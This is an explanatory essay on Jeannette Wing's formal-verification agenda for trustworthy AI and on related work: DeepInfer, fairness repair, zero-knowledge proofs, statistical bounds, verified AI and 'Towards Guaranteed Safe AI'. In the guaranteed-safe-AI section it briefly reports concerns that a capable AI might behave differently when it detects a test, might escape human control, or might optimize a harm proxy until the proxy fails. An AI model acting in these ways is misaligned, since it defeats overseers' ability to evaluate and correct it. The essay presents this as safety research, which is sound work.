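Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) tried to get the assumptions from the model itself, in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*. Their tool, DeepInfer, uses the idea of a weakest precondition from program verification. This is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. For example, if a program doubles x and the result must be at least 10, the weakest precondition is that x is at least 5. DeepInfer starts from a condition on the network's output and works backwards,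 layer by layer, to a condition on each input feature.

A network is much harder to reverse than a doubling program, because its layers have different sizes and many inputs can lead to the same output. DeepInfer approximates the reversal with least squares, so its conditions no longer guarantee anything about the output. The tool instead uses them to warn of possible errors. It counts how often new data violate the conditions, compares the count with the average on validation data, and labels each prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain.

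Ahmed and colleagues tested 29 models on four datasets and report a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong predictions. Most of that correlation seems to come from differences in dataset size, since a model tested on 2,116 bank customers will have more violations and more errors than one tested on 153 patients. Among the 12 bank models, which were all tested on the same customers, violations ranged from 7,370 to 27,241 while errors ranged only from 1,024 to 1,064, and the model with the most violations tied for the fewest errors.

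DeepInfer also performed poorly on some individual models. For one diabetes model, it labeled all 153 predictions correct when 54 were wrong. For one credit model, it labeled 127 of 200 predictions incorrect when only two were.

Even a perfect version would answer only part of Wing's question about unseen data, because a precondition specifies which inputs a model can handle but not how common they will be. A precondition could still be useful for checking inputs after deployment, when the assumptions in D may no longer be true.

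### Repairing an unfair model

Wing listed fixing the model as one way to deal with a counterexample, and Ma and colleagues show how to do this with a proof. The property they prove is individual fairness, which requires that changing only a person's protected attributes, such as gender or race, never changes the decision.

Their tool, ProF, starts with 100 people from the training data. For each one, it calculates bounds on what the network's inner layers could produce for that person and everyone similar, then retrains those layers to tighten the bounds. A solver then searches for the smallest change to the last layer that gives each person and everyone similar to them the same decision. It uses symbolic bounds because plain intervals would require larger changes than necessary. Any solution comes with a proof that the repaired network gives each of the 100 people the same decision as everyone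 similar to them.

The tests covered nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Before the repair, the networks treated an average of 9.2% of the 100 people inconsistently. The repair reduced this to zero, while the best rival method reduced it to 2.8%. Across the full datasets, the average fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, a measured result that the proof does not cover. The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

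Tumlin and colleagues checked closely related properties on networks trained on census data. Using NNV3, they proved that changing only the sensitive attribute would not affect the decision for 87% to 89% of the people tested. When the other attributes could also vary by up to 0.10, the figure fell to between 22% and 27%.

How relevant these results are to discrimination depends on the choice of P. Boetius and colleagues object that a company can satisfy the strict form of individual fairness by not giving the model the protected attribute. The income classifier that was trained without gender would pass perfectly, yet it became less fair to women as a group as it became more accurate. A repair like ProF's removes one real form of unfairness, but an engineer who cares about group rates would still need a verifier that uses D.

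### What can a proof say about accountability?

Wing gives no formula for accountability, but cryptography can make part of it precise. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a citizen who qualifies for a benefit by proving that their income is below $30,000 without disclosing the income.

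In AI, the method lets a company prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights. The company first rewrites the model's computation as a long series of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for steps that don't fit this form. The secret weights w and the public input x must then satisfy C(x, w) = y, where C is the computation and y is the output. An auditor can check the proof without running the model.

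Zero-knowledge proofs would solve a practical problem for Wing's agenda. A regulator who sees a proof that a hiring model is fair cannot tell whether the company actually uses that model. A zero-knowledge proof could establish that it does, and could also confirm a reported accuracy figure on a given dataset. But it would not show that the dataset was representative or that the decision was a good one, so a biased model that runs as declared would still pass.

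Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research deals with a model's individual outputs, while data preparation and training have received much less attention. Many of Wing's concerns about fairness and ethics arise in those two stages. Wing also concedes that researchers can verify only what they manage to formalize. They can formalize the record of what a system did, but not who should answer for a harmful decision, which is a matter for laws and contracts.

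### Confidence bounds and language models

Some tools are faster because they give up certainty. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that runs a network on many sampled inputs and builds a simplified probabilistic model of its behavior. The method uses this model to check whether two groups receive a favorable prediction at similar rates, and to find the hidden units that contribute most to any gap. With enough samples, the estimated rates are close to the true ones with high probability. The method samples inputs uniformly by default, so users who want a result about real people have to supply the real distribution.

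NNV3 also has a statistical mode, which Tumlin and colleagues tried on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. All three properties they checked held, and each check took about two minutes. The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9% confidence, a new input drawn from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output within the calculated limits. Unlike a proof, this leaves open the possibility that a few inputs may break the property, and a small chance that the whole guarantee is wrong.

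Statistical methods can be slower than formal proof. For the ACAS Xu network that breaks its safety rule 1.43% of the time, one statistical method took 65 seconds to show with 99.9% confidence that the rate was at most 3.61%. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues took ten seconds to prove that the rate was at most 2.92%. Statistical methods have the advantage with large models, because the time needed for sampling depends mainly on how long the model takes to run.

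Language models are the extreme case. NNV3 cannot yet handle attention, their core mechanism. The software behind α,β-CROWN can, but proofs about networks that use attention are easy to get wrong. Brix and colleagues note that in the 2024 competition, the tool Marabou could wrongly report that no counterexample existed for image classifiers that use attention. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the error.

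Sampling avoids the need to analyze the network, but it still requires a D, which an engineer can write for a narrow task. Suppose a company wants to know whether a language model writes different reference letters for men and women. D could choose at random from 1,000 job titles, 200 first names and 50 ways of asking for a letter. The company samples 3,000 pairs of requests that differ only in the name and applies a fixed test for bias to each pair of letters. If no pair fails, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of all such pairs would fail.

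That is a useful result, but D contains almost a billion pairs, so up to a million could still fail. A user who looks for bad cases might find them quickly. P also includes the test for bias, so any mistakes in the test carry over to the result. Above all, the bound covers only requests built from these lists. It would suit a form-based product much better than a chatbot, where people can write anything and what they write may change from month to month.

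## Did the article shape later verified-AI programs?

Two well-known research agendas cite Wing's 2021 article, but "verified AI" is older than the article, and "guaranteed safe AI" comes from a paper Wing co-wrote. The citations show that Wing belongs to this line of research, but not that her formulation, D, M ⊨ P, started a new program.

### Verified AI

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) set the goal of AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness. They published a first version in July 2016, in response to a call for papers from a workshop at Carnegie Mellon. Their verifier takes a system S, an environment E and a property Φ, and has to determine whether S satisfies Φ in E. This is the same relation as E, M ⊨ P, written with different letters. The 2017 version cites two earlier works by Wing, a 1990 introduction to formal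 methods and a 1996 survey that she wrote with Edmund Clarke.

*Communications of the ACM* published a later version of "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" in July 2022, nine months after Wing's article. That version cites Wing, but the agenda was already six years old. Wing's article also drew on Seshia's work, since it surveyed VerifAI, a tool he worked on.

The two agendas overlap a good deal:

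| Challenge for verified AI | What Seshia and colleagues suggest | Closest part of Wing's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling the environment | Find the assumptions the system relies on, and monitor them while it runs | Specifying unseen data, and justifying trust in D |
| Writing the specification | Specify the whole system instead of the learned component | Specifications that depend on the task |
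| Modeling systems that learn | Replace the component with a simpler model, and have it explain its predictions | Reasoning about machine-generated code and probabilities |
| Tools for training, testing and verification | Use randomized methods, and methods that return numbers instead of yes or no | Extending verification to distributions |
| Correctness by construction | Build the component with the help of counterexamples, and add checks at run time | Correctness by construction, and compositional proofs |

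They differ most over the environment. Seshia and colleagues point out that device drivers, the subject of SLAM, have a well-defined interface with their surroundings, so a verifier can safely let E include more behaviors than the real surroundings show. For rush-hour traffic, engineers may not even be able to list the variables that matter. If they make E very broad to be safe, the verifier will report many crashes that could never happen.

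They propose that the engineer work backwards from the system to find a set of assumptions, A, that guarantee the property and that the system can check as it runs. For a car that must keep its distance, A might include a limit on how hard the vehicle in front can brake. If A stops being true, a simpler, verified backup controller can take over.

Wing's questions are mostly about justifying D before deployment, whereas this method detects a false assumption afterwards. The method suits a car, which can measure the braking of the vehicle in front many times a second. A hiring tool might need several hundred applications to detect that the applicant pool has changed, and it would have made decisions on those applications by then.

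Seshia and colleagues also doubt that engineers need a formal specification for each learned component. Nobody can define "pedestrian" precisely in terms of pixels, but engineers can easily specify that the car must keep a minimum distance from every object. Wing instead proposes verifying the model on its own, which she writes as D, M ⊨ P. The hiring tool leaves little alternative to verifying the model directly, because demographic parity is a property of the model's own decisions.

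Wing mainly adds questions about the available data and the class of distributions. Seshia and colleagues are more interested in data that formal methods could generate. They suggest "control improvisation", in which a program produces random examples under three constraints. For pictures of traffic, the program might have to keep every car on the road, make most scenes resemble real ones, and avoid producing any one scene too often.

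### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to give quantitative evidence that an AI system is safe. They think tests alone can't provide this evidence, partly because a capable system might behave differently when it detects a test. Their concerns include AI that is more intelligent than people and escapes human control, which is very different from the misread stop signs and biased scores in Wing's article.

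"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" names Wing's article as one of seven "central examples" of its approach. This is the most direct evidence of a link, but it isn't independent, because each of the seven works shares at least one author with the paper. Wing is among the paper's 17 authors, as one of nine credited as contributing authors, and so is Seshia.

The paper also does not trace its origin to Wing. Four of its authors, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and David Dalrymple, trace it to the AI safety summit at Bletchley in Britain, where they realized how similar their agendas were. The team presents the paper as identifying a convergence between existing approaches, and suggests that the General Problem Solver, a program from 1961, was arguably the first to separate the three components they describe.

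Those components are a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces the guarantee. In the formal definition, the AI system is a policy π, a rule for choosing actions on the basis of what it has observed and done so far. For each state of the world and each action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification ψ turns a policy and a world model into a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates

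ψ(π, m)

The system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range. For a self-driving car, ψ might be the probability of driving for an hour without a collision, and the permitted range might be everything above 0.999999.

In Wing's notation, π is M, the verifier is ⊨, and ψ with its permitted range is P. The world model, m, is closest to E. It also fills the role of D, because it determines which inputs the system will receive. m can give a set of distributions instead of a single one, and this set is the counterpart to Wing's class C. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such sets for modeling people. For example, the model lists what a pedestrian might do without estimating how likely each action is, and the verifier has to check all of them.

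Unlike a fixed D, a world model can predict the consequences of the system's outputs. D is enough for demographic parity, which compares inputs with outputs. But proving that a hiring tool will not discourage junior people from applying in future requires a model of how applicants react, because the tool's decisions change the distribution of its later inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from driving. A million safe miles may be weak evidence about the next million if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

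The paper also grades each component by how much safety it would provide, with world models running from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, the assumptions remain implicit in the training data, which Wing wanted to end by writing D down. At level 3, human experts fully audit the model. At level 5, there is no world model because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Wing rejects the equivalent for learned models as too strict. Dalrymple and colleagues think level 5 might suit a sensor but not anything involving social behavior.

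"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. The fairness verifier by Boetius, Leue and Sutter does something very similar, but only for models with a few inputs. The examples in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" of what such AI might do include medical diagnosis, which would need a model of the human body, and stabilizing the climate.

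### Can a world model be accurate enough?

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough, even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, to begin with, that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

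(1 − ε)ⁿ

This makes the guarantee more accurate, but it can also weaken it. If ε is one in a million and a car's controller takes ten steps a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps and the guarantee falls to about 96%. The paper suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Over a ten-second period, the guarantee is 99.99%. But the risks of successive periods add up, so shorter periods help over the full hour only if engineers or monitoring software check the model against what has happened between periods.

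The team also argues, less convincingly, that an AI system can't be very dangerous unless it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The system's knowledge of the world might be spread across billions of weights in a form that nobody can audit. A safety guarantee also has to cover everything that could go wrong, while a plan requires good predictions only along the path the planner chooses.

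The paper acknowledges that it may be impossible for a model of human behavior to be both interpretable and highly accurate. Listing what people might do, without probabilities, keeps the model readable but brings back the rush-hour problem that Seshia and colleagues described, because a list long enough to be safe will include behavior so unlikely that no useful system could pass verification.

Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Wing argues for E and D in much the same way. This argument supports writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to be worth the effort.

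### Could AI write the proofs?

Strong guarantees take a lot of expert work, even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose training an AI system to do this work. Language models would translate statements from the mathematical and computer science literature into formal language, and a second model would try to prove them. Each success would provide training data for both models. To limit the risk, the system would interact only with a theorem prover and learn about little besides mathematics and computer science.

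People would not have to trust this system or understand its proofs, because a separate program can check them. Such a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect.

AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major mathematical results in 2026, so this part of the plan looks much more realistic than it did two years earlier. A shortage of human experts is now a weaker argument against formal verification. But the number of cases in proofs about neural networks still grows rapidly, which slows today's verifiers.

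A proof checker also confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. That is enough for a mathematician, but a company that wants to rely on a proof about its hiring tool also needs its assumptions about next year's applicants to be true. Reducing the work needed to prove D, M ⊨ P (that model M has property P under data assumptions D) does not make D any more reliable.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticizing them, and finding cases where two candidates disagree. For the hiring tool, it might find the 60/40 applicant pool, where the tool fails demographic parity but can still meet equalized odds. That case would help a company understand its choice of P, but the company would still have to choose.

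Broader properties are harder to verify. Verifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on facts about the user's life. Verifying that it never gives advice it believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. Engineers could substitute something easier to measure, but a measure that tracks harm well under normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it.

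The paper's near-term suggestions avoid most of these problems. They include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. These properties are much closer to SLAM's rules for device drivers than to fairness across a changing population.

### Funders

Public funders were supporting this kind of research before Wing's article appeared. In their 2017 preprint, Seshia and colleagues acknowledge NSF grants and support from a research center sponsored in part by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, which dealt with the safety of systems that learn, also predates the article. Dalrymple was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, when he and Wing worked on the 2024 paper, but their co-authorship is not evidence that Wing's article influenced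 what the agency funds.

### Wing's later talks and the New York center

Wing has kept promoting the agenda. She presented it to security researchers in an April 2022 keynote, *Trustworthy AI*, and again in October 2024 at a conference in Washington on trust, privacy and security in intelligent systems. The title slide of the 2024 talk, also called *Trustworthy AI*, lists the guaranteed safe AI paper beside her 2021 article. By then she had also added examples of language models inventing things, such as nonexistent references and a patient's body mass index when the record contained no weight.

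In the slides on ethics, Wing also warns that dishonest scientists could use generative AI to fabricate data in ways that are hard or impossible to detect, and that the public might trust science less as a result. But the technical core is still D, M ⊨ P and the questions from the article, and she does not replace D with a world model.

In June 2025, Wing taught the same material at a summer school in Oregon, where three students compiled the lecture notes, *Trustworthy AI*. The notes don't show what the students went on to do, though teaching may turn out to be an effective way to spread the agenda.

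Wing gained a more direct way to influence research in November 2026, when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. The center is based at Binghamton University, and Wing and Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, are its interim co-directors. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), it will connect more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their institutions around the state. Donors have given $30 million, and the State University of New York has invested an initial $25 million in research. The scientists will also have access to Empire AI, the state's $500 million computing initiative.

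The center's main announced task is testing. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reports that it will independently test the most advanced AI systems, conduct research and train safety experts. Its researchers will examine whether systems are secure and whether they can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). Several of these concerns are on Wing's list of trust properties, but they are common to most work on AI safety, so the overlap is weak evidence of her influence.

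The plans do include formal verification, one of several fields in which the state intends to recruit nationally. Others include the mathematical limits of AI, hardware security, and the behavior of complex autonomous systems. None of the announced plans commits the center to proving properties of the frontier models it tests, which are far larger than the networks in current fairness proofs. The verification researchers could start with smaller models or with the software around a large one. They could also work with the testers on D, since a test result, like a proof, is useful only if its data resemble what the system will receive in use.
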